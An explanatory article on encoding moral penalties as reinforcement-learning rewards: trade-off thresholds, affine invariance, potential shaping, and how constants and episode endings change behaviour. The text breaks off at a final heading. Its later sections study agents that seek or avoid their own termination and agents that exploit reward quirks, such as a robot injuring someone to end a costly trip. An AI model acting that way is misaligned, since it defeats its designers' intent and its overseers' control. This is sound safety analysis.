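# What the size of a reward means: scaling, normalisation and the discounting of delayed harms

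## How is a moral requirement written as a reward?

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. After the agent acts, it receives a number called the reward, and the training method adjusts the program so that it collects a larger total over time. Engineers train robots, driving software, game-playing programs and language models this way. Anyone who wants such a system to respect a moral requirement, such as not injuring people, has to include that requirement in the training objective, and a common way is to give it a number too. A delivery might add 10 to the total, for example, and an injury might subtract 100. The injury penalty sets how much risk of injury the agent should accept in exchange for a given amount of other reward. This is narrower and more exact than a statement of how bad an injury is.

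Take an imaginary courier robot that carries parcels across a park. Its designer has written down four rewards:

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Delivering a parcel | +10 |
| Trampling a flowerbed | −1 |
| Injuring a pedestrian | −100 |
| Doing nothing | 0 |

### States, actions and returns

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process, in which time runs in steps. At each step the agent is in a state and picks an action. For the courier robot, the state might consist of its position, its battery level and whatever its cameras detect, and the action might be turning left or waiting. The environment, meaning everything outside the agent's control, then moves to a new state, and the reward function produces a number. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the state holds everything about the past that matters for what happens next. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions,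 and it assigns a probability to each available action in every state. One run from start to finish is an episode.

Training aims at the return, which is the sum of the rewards from the present step onwards, with later rewards usually counting for less:

Gₜ = rₜ + γ rₜ₊₁ + γ² rₜ₊₂ + γ³ rₜ₊₃ + …

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and the discount factor γ (gamma) is a number from 0 to 1. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) gives two reasons for discounting. It keeps the sum finite when a task has no end, provided γ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded, and it puts more weight on the near future, so the agent tends to reach its goals sooner. Discounting can also be read as assuming that the interaction has a probability of 1 − γ of ending at the next step. When γ is 0, the agent pursues only the immediate reward. When the length of the task is known in advance, γ can be 1.

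Suppose γ is 0.99 and the robot has two routes to the same door. The short one crosses a flowerbed, which costs 1 immediately, and brings the +10 fifteen steps later. The long one avoids the flowerbed and takes seventeen steps. Since 0.99¹⁵ is about 0.86 and 0.99¹⁷ about 0.84, the short route has a return of −1 + 8.6 = 7.6 and the long route a return of 8.4. The robot should walk round. Two extra steps of delay cost it less than 0.2, and the flowerbed costs 1. (In this example the harm comes first and counts in full; harms that come late are another matter.)

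Because the world is partly random, training uses expected returns, which are averages weighted by probability. The value of a state under a given policy is the expected return from that state onwards if the agent follows the policy. The value of an action in that state is the expected return if the agent takes that action first and then follows the policy. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return.

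The advantage of an action is its own value minus the value of the state:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

where Q stands for the value of action a in state s and V for the value of the state. If the robot currently tosses a coin between its two routes, the state is worth about 8.0, the short route has an advantage of about −0.4 and the long route one of about +0.4. Many training methods work directly on these differences. They raise the probability of actions with a positive advantage and lower it for the others, more strongly the larger the advantage is. In such a method a penalty for harm affects the policy only through the advantages it produces.

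### A penalty inside a single reward

In the simplest encoding, used in the courier robot's table, harm is a negative entry in the same reward function as the task. Research on self-driving cars has long used this encoding. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the standard collision term as a negative number that the designer sets by hand. Some designs increase the penalty with the car's speed at impact, and others calculate it from the damage. Others replace the one-off penalty with a continuous measure of risk, based on the distance to the nearest vehicles or the time left before a collision.

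Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *The Ethical Decision Head*, designed a controller for moments when braking can no longer prevent a crash and the car must keep its course, swerve left or swerve right. One optional term in their reward, off by default, subtracts 100 if the car swerves into a pedestrian. They made this penalty large relative to any positive reward the car could earn, so that the policy would never select such a swerve. A large enough penalty is enough to rule out that swerve in their set-up because the state already contains the number of pedestrians in each path, so the penalty follows from the choice with certainty.

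A courier robot seldom has that certainty. Suppose a trip carries a probability p of injuring someone. The robot earns 10 for the delivery and loses 100 with probability p, so the expected return, leaving discounting aside, is

10 − 100p.

Doing nothing earns 0, so the robot should take the delivery only if 10 − 100p is above zero, which means the probability of harm, p, must be below 0.1. At a risk of 5% the trip is worth +5 and the robot should go, but at 15% it is worth −5 and the robot should stay. At 9% the trip is worth +1, so the robot should still go even though it has nearly one chance in ten of hurting a person.

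The penalty and the reward together set this threshold of 10%. The trade-off ratio is the size of the penalty divided by the size of the reward for the benefit, here 100 divided by 10, and the threshold is its reciprocal. Raising the penalty to 1,000 would lower the threshold to 1%, though choosing the penalty is harder than the arithmetic suggests.

The threshold also depends on what happens after an injury. The formula assumes that the robot still delivers its parcel. If an injury ends the trip, the expected return becomes 10(1 − p) − 100p, and the threshold falls to about 9.1%. The reward for trampling a flowerbed is −1, so the robot should trample one whenever doing so lowers the risk of injury by more than one percentage point, and it should trample up to nine to complete a delivery. A designer who chooses −1 and −100 sets all of these trade-offs, even if she hasn't worked them out.

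Knox, Allievi and colleagues calculated indifference points for other people's reward functions in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021). An indifference point is the crash probability at which setting off has the same expected return as staying parked, like the courier robot's 10%. They compared three outcomes: a car stays parked, it reaches its destination, or it drives well and crashes halfway. Of the ten papers they examined on reinforcement learning for driving, nine gave enough information for the calculation. In seven of the nine, crashing halfway earned a higher return than staying parked, so setting off was the better choice even if a crash was certain. The other two had indifference points, but even under the stricter one, setting off was worthwhile for a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as a legally drunk American driver aged 16 or 17.

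The human figures in this comparison are rough estimates, and one of the nine papers concerned a racing video game, to which road-safety standards hardly apply. Knox and colleagues also left discounting out of their calculation, although nearly all the papers used it in training. These caveats are far too small to explain a gap of three orders of magnitude. All eight teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues said they had tuned their rewards by trial and error until the car drove acceptably. Designers can do this without ever working out how much crash risk the rewards permit.

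Better numbers would move the break-even point, but no finite numbers can remove it. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) lists five axioms that preferences between outcomes must satisfy for a goal to be written as a sum of rewards to maximise. One of them, continuity, requires a break-even point. If A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C must be exactly as good as B. Let A be a delivery, B doing nothing and C an injury. Someone who holds that a delivery never justifies any risk of injury, however small, rejects this axiom, and no finite penalty can express that view for every possible risk.

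### A separate moral reward with a weight

A designer can also keep two reward functions apart, one for the task and one for ethics, and add them with a weight:

R = R_task + w · R_moral

The number w is the ethical weight. If the courier robot's moral reward is −1 for an injury and −0.01 for a flowerbed, and w is 100, the sum reproduces the table exactly, including the 10% threshold, so the agent faces the same problem as before. The practical advantage is that the designer can now adjust all the moral terms together by changing w. At w = 50 the robot should accept injury risks of up to 20%, and at w = 1,000 the limit is 1%. But raising w to 1,000 also makes the penalty for trampling a flowerbed as large as the reward for a whole delivery.

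*Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik, 2024) reviews work of this kind, which is usually called multi-objective reinforcement learning. One recurring test in the review is a "public civility game", in which rubbish blocks the agent's way to its goal and the agent must learn to carry it to a bin instead of throwing it at the other agents. If the task and moral rewards are combined in a weighted sum, the moral reward for using the bin has to outweigh the task reward the agent loses by making the detour.

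The moral reward need not come from a table. In the default version of their crash controller, Mbrice and colleagues gave a weight of 0.3 to a hand-written safety reward and 0.7 to a reward learned from people. Raters saw pairs of simulated drives and marked the more ethically appropriate one, and a statistical model turned those choices into scores. The larger the difference between two drives' scores, the more likely a rater is to prefer the higher-scoring one. The trained agent followed a casualty-minimising rule in only 42.5% of the test scenarios, which Mbrice and colleagues trace to the raters' tendency to favour self-sacrifice over saving the most people. With two raters and forty test scenarios, the result is very weak evidence about people in general. But it does illustrate that changing the weight changes how strongly the moral reward counts without changing what that reward measures.

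Some multi-objective methods keep the reward as a list of separate numbers instead of adding them up. Bowling and colleagues cite a proof by Miura that such lists can express strictly more goals than a single number can. They note that the extra goals break at least one of the axioms.

### A constraint

The third encoding limits harm instead of counting it in the quantity the agent maximises. In a constrained Markov decision process, the agent maximises its expected task return while keeping the expected total of some other quantity within a bound. The courier robot, for example, might have to earn as much as possible from deliveries while keeping expected injuries at or below 0.1 per trip.

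If the robot is only choosing between going and staying, a 10% limit on injury risk gives nearly the same behaviour as the penalty of 100. But if the reward for a delivery rises from 10 to 20, the penalised robot should accept injury risks of up to 20%, while the constrained robot stays at 10%. A constraint doesn't set how many parcels are worth an injury, although someone still has to pick the limit. Vishwanath and colleagues also describe a stricter variant, a form of safe reinforcement learning, in which the agent must respect the limit during training as well as afterwards.

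Because a constraint limits average risk, adding the same chance of staying at the depot to two plans can reverse their order. Bowling and colleagues built a small abstract example of this, and the same pattern appears with the courier robot. Plan A delivers the parcel half the time and carries a 10% risk of injury, for an expected task return of 5. Plan B always delivers, for a return of 10, but carries a 20% risk. Plan B breaks the limit, so Plan A ranks higher. If a coin toss decides beforehand whether the robot goes out at all, Plan A has a 5% risk and an expected return of 2.5, while Plan B has a 10% risk and an expected return of 5. Both plans are now within the limit, so Plan B ranks higher.

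Another of the five axioms, independence, rules out this kind of reversal. Designers therefore cannot always rewrite a constrained problem as an ordinary one with a single reward. Whether this counts against constraints is debatable. Someone who sees a moral limit as something other than a penalty to be weighed against rewards will not be surprised that penalties fail to reproduce it, but may dislike a limit that an agent can satisfy by tossing a coin.

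### How common each encoding is

Vishwanath and colleagues reviewed work on reinforcement learning and machine ethics published before 4 January 2024. They searched seven databases and kept either 62 or 48 papers from 605 results; their text gives both figures. Their tables list 22 papers that changed the reward function to obtain ethical behaviour, 8 that changed the policy, 3 the value function, 2 the objective and 4 something else. A few papers appear under more than one heading.

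In the review, 14 papers used ordinary reinforcement learning and 13 used the multi-objective kind. Another 7 used inverse reinforcement learning, in which the agent infers a reward function from demonstrations of good behaviour, and only 3 used constrained or safe reinforcement learning. These categories only roughly match the three encodings. Papers that put a penalty inside a single reward would fall in the ordinary group, but that group also includes papers that do other things, so the review gives no exact count for that encoding. Changing the reward is by far the most common step.

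Most of this work therefore expresses moral requirements through the relative sizes of rewards, which also set the courier robot's 10% threshold. Clipping, normalisation and discounting can each change such a threshold even if the −100 in the designer's code stays the same.

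## Why does multiplying or shifting every reward leave the best behaviour unchanged?

A designer can also change every number in the reward function and leave every threshold where it was. If she multiplies the courier robot's rewards by 100, a delivery earns 1,000 and an injury costs 10,000, but the break-even risk of injury is still 10%. If the robot's work never ends, she can add the same amount to the reward at every step as well. The two changes together make a positive affine transformation:

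new reward = a × old reward + b, with a above zero.

### The proof for a task that never ends

Suppose the robot works forever and γ is below 1. Let r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on be the rewards in one run, and let G be their discounted sum. After the change, the return of the same run is

G′ = (a r₀ + b) + γ(a r₁ + b) + γ²(a r₂ + b) + …

Collecting the terms with a and the terms with b gives

G′ = a(r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + …) + b(1 + γ + γ² + …).

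The first bracket is the old return G. Call the second bracket S. Multiplying S by γ gives the same series without its first term, so γS = S − 1, and therefore S = 1/(1 − γ). This leaves

G′ = aG + b/(1 − γ).

The equation holds for every run, so it also holds for the average over runs. If a policy had expected return V before the change, it has aV + b/(1 − γ) afterwards. For any two policies the constant cancels:

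V₁′ − V₂′ = a(V₁ − V₂).

Because a is positive, the ranking of policies stays the same, so the best policy is still the best. A negative a would reverse the ranking, and an a of zero would make all policies equal.

Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.99, and a careful policy has an expected return of 60 while a hasty one has 55. If the designer doubles every reward and then adds 3 per step, the expected returns become 420 and 410. The added 3 contributes 3/(1 − 0.99) = 300 to each. That 300 cancels when one value is subtracted from another, so advantages only double.

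The constant is harmless because every policy lives through the same steps. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a quantity that makes this easy to see. The occupancy measure of a policy lists how often the policy passes through each kind of step, counting later steps for less. Multiplying each entry by the reward for that kind of step and adding up gives the expected return. The entries themselves always add up to 1/(1 − γ), whatever the policy does, so a flat payment per step is worth the same to all policies. (In a task that ends, policies can differ in how many steps they take, and then the argument breaks down.)

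"Every reward" has to include the reward for nothing happening. A forum post, *Quick puzzle about utility functions under affine transformations*, shows how easy this is to overlook. Someone values vanilla at 3, chocolate at 8 and getting neither at 0, and so prefers a 50% chance of chocolate, worth 4, to vanilla for certain. Adding 4 only to the two flavours makes the gamble worth 6 and vanilla worth 7, which seems to reverse the preference. Adding 4 to getting neither as well makes the gamble worth 8, so it is still preferred. A designer who adds 5 to each event in the courier robot's table but forgets the steps on which the robot waits makes the same mistake and changes the task.

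Höftmann, Robine and Harmeling (2026), in *Relative Value Learning*, built a training method that relies on the constant being irrelevant. Standard methods often train a second network, the critic, to estimate the value of each state. Their critic estimates only the difference in value between two states, so it needs no absolute level. They combined it with PPO, a widely used training algorithm, and on 49 Atari games it was competitive with ordinary PPO. The proof above shows only which policy is best, and the arbitrary level can still affect how easily a training method finds that policy. To compute advantages, they had to set the value of the first state of each run to zero, which leaves the average update unchanged but can make individual updates noisier.

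### The same freedom in utility theory

The result is older than reinforcement learning. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if a person's preferences between gambles satisfy four axioms, we can assign each outcome a number, its utility, such that she always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. Two of the axioms are continuity and independence, from the previous section. The others are completeness, which requires that for any two gambles she either prefers one or considers them equally good, and transitivity, which rules out circular preferences. Bowling and colleagues kept these four axioms and added one about time.

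The utilities are unique up to a positive affine transformation. Denti (2015), in *Expected Utility*, calls the proof simple, and the courier robot is enough to show the idea. Give an injury the number 0 and a delivery the number 1. These two choices are free, as long as the better outcome gets the higher number. The number for doing nothing is then no longer free. By continuity there is some gamble, with a chance q of a delivery and otherwise an injury, that is exactly as good as doing nothing. The expected utility of that gamble is q, so the utility of doing nothing has to be q too. Under the designer's table, q solves

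10q − 100(1 − q) = 0,

which gives 10/11, or about 0.909. The numbers 1, 0.909 and 0 therefore express the same preferences as 10, 0 and −100. (The remaining 1/11 is the threshold of 9.1% that the previous section found for a trip that an injury cuts short.)

Choosing the first two numbers sets a zero and a unit, as on a thermometer. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a textbook, contrasts temperature with length and mass, for which only the unit is a matter of convention. An arm four times as long as a pencil in centimetres is also four times as long in inches. Ratios of temperatures, however, depend on the scale, since 20 °C and 10 °C convert to 68 °F and 50 °F. Ratios of temperature differences are the same on both scales. The rise from 10 °C to 30 °C is twice the rise from 10 °C to 20 °C, and in Fahrenheit the two rises are 36 and 18 degrees.

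Bowling and colleagues show how to express a ratio of differences purely as indifference between gambles, so choices can reveal it, even though it may look like a claim about strength of feeling. The courier robot's 10/11 is an example. Holding that an injury is ten times as far below doing nothing as a delivery is above it means being indifferent between doing nothing and a gamble with a 10/11 chance of a delivery and a 1/11 chance of an injury. Suppes and Winet, in *An Axiomatization of Utility Based on the Notion of Utility Differences*, started from axioms about differences in utility instead of gambles and reached the same freedom to choose a zero and a unit.

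Utility theory assigns numbers to whole courses of events, while a reward function assigns them to single steps, so the two don't match exactly. Bowling and colleagues prove a theorem about rewards that allows multiplying every reward by a positive number but not adding a constant, because they also compare histories of different lengths.

### Why the order of outcomes is not enough

The order of the outcomes is all that matters for a single choice between outcomes that are certain, though not for every decision. If the robot could simply pick a delivery, nothing or an injury, any three numbers in the right order would lead to the same pick.

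Risk changes this. Compare the rewards 10, 0 and −100 with the rewards 10, 0 and −11. The order is the same. Now offer the robot a trip that certainly delivers the parcel but has a 50% chance of injuring someone. Under the first set of rewards the trip is worth 10 − 50 = −40, and the robot should stay at the depot. Under the second it is worth 10 − 5.5 = +4.5, and the robot should go. The break-even risk is 10% in the first case and about 91% in the second. A designer who checks only that a trip with a certain injury scores below staying put will find nothing wrong with −11, since 10 − 11 is still negative. (Seven of the nine driving rewards that Knox and colleagues examined failed even this check.)

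The order is enough in one special case. In an appendix to his doctoral thesis, Mark Humphrys of Dublin City University considered an agent with only two possible rewards, r for a good event and a smaller number s for anything else. Let c be the discounted number of times the agent can expect r after taking one action, and d the same for s, so that the action is worth cr + ds. A second action is worth er + fs. Since every step brings one reward or the other, c + d equals e + f, and the difference between the two actions simplifies to

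(c − e)(r − s).

The second factor is positive by assumption, so the sign depends only on which action brings the good event more often. Rewards of 10 and 9 therefore lead to the same best action as rewards of 10 and 0, even when outcomes involve chance. The affine result explains why, since multiplying 10 and 9 by ten and then subtracting 90 gives 10 and 0. Two rewards have only one difference between them, so there is no ratio of differences that could be set incorrectly.

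With three different rewards, the best behaviour can depend on their sizes as well as their order. Humphrys, in *3-reward (or more) reward functions*, describes an agent with separate rewards for a best event, a good event and everything else. One action brings good events over the first four steps, and the other gives these up for the best event on the fifth. If the reward for the best event is raised far enough while the other two stay fixed, the agent switches from the first action to the second, although the order of the rewards never changes. With rewards of 3, 1 and 0 and no discounting, four good events outweigh one best event, but with 5, 1 and 0 they don't. The sizes matter even though every outcome is certain, because the agent adds up rewards over time. For the same reason, the courier robot's willingness to trample nine flowerbeds for one delivery depends on the sizes of its rewards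 as well as on trampling being bad.

The difference between order and size also matters when a designer learns rewards from people's comparisons instead of writing them down. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) examines what unlimited data of this kind would reveal. If raters always pick the behaviour with the higher return, their answers show only which return is higher, which may not be enough to find the best policy in environments with chance. If raters make mistakes more often when the two returns are close, the frequency of mistakes reveals how large the differences are, and the comparisons are then enough to find the best policy. Fallible raters can therefore be more informative than perfect ones, but only if their mistakes follow the pattern that the model assumes, and real people's mistakes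 are unlikely to follow it exactly.

### Which other changes are safe?

Designers often add small extra rewards to speed up learning, such as a bonus for getting nearer to the door. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out when such extras are safe. Give each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and add to each step the discounted potential of the state it leads to minus the potential of the state it leaves:

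new reward = old reward + γΦ(next state) − Φ(present state).

This is potential-based shaping. In the return, the potential added on entering a state cancels against the potential subtracted on leaving it one step later. As long as the potentials are bounded and γ is below 1, only the potential of the first state remains, so G′ = G − Φ(s₀). The robot has no influence over where it starts, so every policy loses the same amount.

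Suppose the spot beside the door has a potential of 5 and every other spot has 0. With γ at 0.99, stepping up to the door earns an extra 4.95. Stepping back brings a penalty of 5 one step later, which is also 4.95 after discounting, so going back and forth earns nothing. With a plain bonus of 5 for each approach and no penalty for retreating, a robot that went back and forth forever would collect a discounted total of about 251, while one that delivered a parcel every fifteen steps would collect only about 61. Ng and colleagues trace some well-known bugs of this sort to extra rewards that do not come from a potential.

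Adding a constant to every reward is a special case of potential-based shaping. A potential of −300 in every state adds 0.99 × (−300) + 300 = 3 to each step and 300 to every return, as in the careful and hasty example. Ng and colleagues also proved that for any change other than scaling and potential-based shaping, there may be an environment in which the new best policy is a poor one by the old rewards. A designer who knows nothing about how the world responds to the robot's actions can therefore rely only on these two changes to preserve the best policy.

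Shaping can still affect training. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that for several learning algorithms shaping has the same effect as starting with different guesses about the value of each action. The original guarantee assumes that the potential stays fixed. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, compared twelve families of methods whose extra rewards may change during training, and for these the guarantee needs further conditions.

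The more we know about the environment, the more ways we can change the reward without changing the best behaviour. Skalse and colleagues catalogued these changes for tasks with finitely many states and actions. One is redistribution, which moves reward between the possible results of an action and keeps the average the same. Suppose crossing the main path injures someone 10% of the time. A penalty of 100 for each injury and a flat penalty of 10 for every crossing have the same expected value, so they lead to the same best policy, although most people would not recognise the flat penalty as a rule against hurting anyone. They are equivalent only at that level of risk. On a quiet path with a 1% risk, the expected injury penalty falls to 1 while the flat penalty stays at 10. Skalse and colleagues proved that if an action's consequences differ between the training environment and a new one,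 a redistribution that leaves expected rewards unchanged in the first can give that action any expected reward in the second.

Their broadest class contains every change that keeps the best policies the same in one given environment. Pick any new value Ψ(s) for each state. The changed rewards must then satisfy

expected value of [new reward + γΨ(next state)] ≤ Ψ(present state)

for every action, with equality for exactly those actions that were optimal before. The best actions stay the best, and the others may fall short by any margin at all.

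A change to the rewards can leave the best policy the same and still reorder the others. Suppose the robot has three options: stay at the depot, make a delivery with a 15% risk of injury, or wander through seven flowerbeds and come home. With an injury penalty of 100, these are worth 0, −5 and −7. With a penalty of 1,000, they are worth 0, −140 and −7. Staying is best in both cases, but the delivery drops from second to last. Training often stops short of the best policy, so Skalse and colleagues suggest that it may be prudent to preserve the whole ranking. Skalse and Abate later found that two reward functions rank all policies alike if and only if some combination of scaling, potential-based shaping and redistribution turns one into the other.

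| Change to the rewards | Same best policies? | Same ranking of all policies? | Where it holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply all by a positive number | Yes | Yes | Any environment |
| Add a constant to every step | Yes | Yes | Any task that never ends |
| Potential-based shaping | Yes | Yes | Any environment with the same γ |
| Redistribution between results of an action | Yes | Yes | Only with the same probabilities |
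| Any change that meets the Ψ condition | Yes | Not always | Only with the same probabilities and γ |
| Any change that keeps the order of rewards | Not always | Not always | Single choices between certain outcomes |

### What a moral penalty means

Suppose one designer gives a robot a reward of 10 for a delivery and −100 for an injury, and another gives 100 and −1,000. The two robots should behave identically, so the larger penalty alone doesn't show that the second designer takes injuries more seriously. Adding the same amount to the reward at every step of a never-ending task with one event per step also leaves the best policy unchanged. If the first designer adds 200, a delivery earns 210, doing nothing earns 200 and an injury earns 100. The robot's best policy is the same as before, even though it now gets a positive reward for hurting someone.

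The number −100 therefore has no moral content on its own, but the statement that an injury is as bad as ten deliveries are good does, provided that "good" and "bad" mean better and worse than doing nothing. In the shifted version an injury is 100 below doing nothing and a delivery is 10 above it, so the ratio is still ten. The courier robot's table has four numbers, and a designer can choose two of them arbitrarily to set the zero and the unit. Anyone who objects to the robot's ethics therefore has to object to one of the two remaining ratios: an injury counts as much as ten deliveries, and a flowerbed counts as much as a tenth of a delivery.

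Reading such a ratio off the code takes care, because shaping can split a penalty between steps. Suppose an injury puts the robot in a special state for one step, whatever it does, and that state has a potential of 50 while all others have 0. With γ at 0.99, the entry for the injury becomes −100 + 49.5 = −50.5, and leaving the special state on the next step adds −50. Discounted to the moment of the injury, the total is still −100. A reader who looked only at the entry marked "injury" would think the designer had halved the penalty. Comparing whole sequences of events, with and without the injury, avoids this error.

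Comparing two reward functions entry by entry is unreliable for the same reason. Skalse and Abate point out that a reward function and a large multiple of it can be arbitrarily far apart numerically and still rank all policies the same way. A tiny reward function and its negative are almost equal numerically but rank policies in reverse order. Skalse and Abate propose distance measures that remove shaping and redistribution, rescale what is left to a standard size, and then compare. The distance is zero exactly when the two rankings agree.

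All of this requires the same factor for every reward, so it does not cover a change in the ethical weight, which applies only to the moral part. Humphrys studied a related case, in which several agents with separate reward functions compete to choose the next action. Multiplying all of one agent's rewards by the same positive number leaves its own preferred policy unchanged, which he compares to changing the unit of measurement, but it changes how strongly that agent competes with the others. In his two-reward examples, an agent with rewards of 8 and 5 is stronger than one with 2 and 0, which is stronger than one with 10 and 9.

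## When does adding a constant change behaviour after all?

The proof for never-ending tasks relied on every policy collecting the added constant equally often. Most real tasks end, and the agent's actions often determine when. Without discounting, adding b to the reward at each step adds bN to the total for an episode of N steps. A positive constant therefore favours longer episodes, and a negative one favours shorter ones. Multiplying every reward by a positive number still leaves the ranking of policies unchanged in such tasks.

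### The safe route and the shortcut

Suppose the courier robot earns 10 for finishing a delivery, and each step costs 0.1 so that it doesn't dawdle. The safe route takes 30 steps. A shortcut takes only 5 but does some harm, for which the designer charges 2. Without discounting, the returns are

safe route: 10 − 30 × 0.1 = 7
shortcut: 10 − 5 × 0.1 − 2 = 7.5

so the robot should take the shortcut. Now the designer adds 0.1 to the reward at every step, which cancels the step cost. The safe route is worth 10 and the shortcut 8, so the robot should take the safe route. The charge for the harm is still 2 and the payment for finishing is still 10.

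Adding the constant changed the penalty for delay. The shortcut saves 25 steps, so at a penalty of 0.1 per step it avoids 2.5 in penalties, more than the penalty of 2 for the harm. If the step penalty is below 0.08, the shortcut avoids less than 2 and the safe route wins. A designer may have added the step penalty only to make the robot hurry, but it also determines how much harm the robot should do to save time. A harm penalty of 2 equals 20 steps of delay at 0.1 per step, and 200 steps at 0.01.

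Discounting weakens the effect without removing it. When γ is 0.99, the extra 0.1 per step adds about 2.6 to the safe route and 0.5 to the shortcut.

### The reward after the end

We can treat a task that ends as one that continues forever. After the last step, the agent enters an absorbing state, which it can never leave and where every further step brings a reward of 0. A designer who adds 0.1 to each step of the trip but leaves the reward in this state at 0 hasn't added the constant to every reward, just like the designer who forgot the steps on which the robot waits.

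Giving the robot 0.1 per step in the ended state as well restores the invariance. Over a span of 30 steps, the robot that takes the shortcut finishes after 5 and spends the other 25 in the ended state, earning 2.5 there. Its total is 10.5 against 10 for the safe route, so the shortcut leads by 0.5, as it did originally. Over any longer span, both totals grow by the same amount. If γ is 0.99, the endless rewards of 0.1 are worth 9.9 at the moment of finishing, so the designer can replace them with a single reward of 9.9 at that moment. This repair preserves the original trade-offs, good or bad, so here it makes the robot prefer the harmful shortcut again.

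The constant matters even more if the harm itself ends the episode. In the original table, a delivery earns +10 and an injury −100. Suppose an injury also stops the trip, the robot is 60 steps from the door, and the designer has added a penalty of 2 per step. Carrying on to the door is then worth 10 − 120 = −110, while injuring someone on the next step is worth −2 − 100 = −102, so the robot gets more reward by injuring someone. If she had added a bonus of 2 per step instead, carrying on would be worth 130 and the injury −98. Carrying on is therefore better than injuring someone by 110 with no constant and by 228 with the bonus, but worse by 8 with the penalty, even though the table gives −100 for an injury in all three cases.

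### An idealised agent that avoids or seeks its own end

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, proved an extreme version of this result for AIμ, an idealised agent that knows the exact probability of everything its environment might do and always picks the action with the highest expected return. They define death as the agent receiving no more input and taking no more actions.

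In Martin and colleagues' model, the probabilities of all possible next inputs can add up to less than 1, and they interpret the shortfall as the agent's chance of dying at that step. If the probabilities add up to 0.9, that chance is 10%. The model doesn't specify a reward for death, but they proved that AIμ behaves exactly as if death were an absorbing state with a reward of 0.

To show this, they built a second environment in which the missing 10% goes to a death input, which repeats forever and always brings a reward of 0. The expected return is the sum of each possible reward times its probability. Every reward the agent can receive while alive has the same probability in both environments, and the rewards after death add nothing, so any policy has the same value in both.

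Two theorems follow. If rewards are bounded and never negative, AIμ avoids any action that leads to certain, immediate death, provided some other action has a nonzero value. That value must be positive, and death is worth exactly 0. If all rewards are negative, AIμ takes such a fatal action whenever one is available, because everything else is worth less than 0. Subtracting 1 from rewards between 0 and 1 moves them to between −1 and 0, which turns death from the worst possible outcome into the best. A designer can prevent this by including an explicit death state and shifting its reward along with the others.

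The theorems cover only certain death, but the preference can also reverse when death is a risk. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) describes an environment with two actions. One always gives a reward of 1. The other gives 2, but half the time it ends everything before giving the reward. Each step of delay halves the weight of a reward. Always choosing the safe action is worth 1, and always choosing the risky one is worth 2/3. If we subtract 3 from both rewards, the safe policy is worth −2 and the risky one −1/3, so the risky policy is better.

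AIμ is a mathematical ideal that no computer could run, and Martin and colleagues warn that it would be naive to expect every agent to behave like it. Even its close relative AIXI, which has to learn how its environment works, can behave differently. AIXI never observes its own death, so each risk it survives makes it more confident that its environment is safe. Wyeth and Hutter also question whether the shortfall in probability represents a chance of death. They know of no strong argument that it does, and they think it is just as natural to read it as ignorance about what comes next. Their objection matters for theories of ideal agents, but it doesn't affect the courier robot, whose episodes actually end and are followed by a reward of 0.

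Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a safety device, so that an agent would destroy itself once it was able to, before it became dangerous. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent would itself be a safety risk. One possible example is the robot that injures a pedestrian to end its trip.

### Learned rewards that are always positive or always negative

Between 2018 and 2021, researchers ran into the same problem in imitation learning, where an agent learns from an expert's demonstrations instead of a hand-written reward. In the adversarial version, a second network, the discriminator, looks at each step and estimates the probability D that it came from the expert. A formula then turns D into a reward. Two formulas were common:

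−log(1 − D), which is never negative, and
log D, which is never positive.

Both give more reward to steps that look more like the expert's. But since the reward is 0 after an episode ends, the first gives the agent a reason to keep the episode going and the second a reason to end it. Researchers call these effects survival bias and termination bias.

*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) illustrates survival bias with three states. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. The positive formula gives a reward of about 0.30 for the expert's first step, 0.48 for the second, and almost nothing for stepping back from state 2 to state 1. With γ at 0.99, copying the expert has a return of about 0.77. Going to state 2, back to state 1, and then through state 2 again to the goal has a return of about 1.06, so the agent does better by taking a detour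 the expert never took.

Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, worked out when such an agent would rather never finish. Suppose a perfect discriminator gives R for each expert action and 0 for anything else, and the agent is one step from the goal. Finishing earns R and nothing more. Alternating between a wrong action and an expert one earns R on every second step forever, which is worth

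γR + γ³R + γ⁵R + … = γR/(1 − γ²).

This is at least R whenever γ is at least 0.618. At 0.99 it is almost 50 times R.

A constant reward carries no information about the task, but it can still shape behaviour when episodes can end. Kostrikov and colleagues tested a constant reward on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends if it falls. They left the discriminator untrained, with D fixed at 0.5, so every step gave the same positive reward. The robot reached about a third of the expert's score and did better than one trained to copy the demonstrations directly. Staying upright earned more reward by prolonging the episode, and it is also a large part of success on this task.

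The positive formula failed on tasks that an agent should finish quickly. Kostrikov and colleagues had people in virtual-reality headsets control a simulated robot arm, which had to reach one of three blocks or push one block next to another. An agent trained with the positive formula on 600 demonstrations completely failed to learn the expert's behaviour. It learned quickly once they marked the ended state as a separate state and let the discriminator learn a reward for it, instead of assuming a reward of 0. They found training much less stable when they instead added the value of the ended state as a lump sum.

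### When an episode can end in several ways

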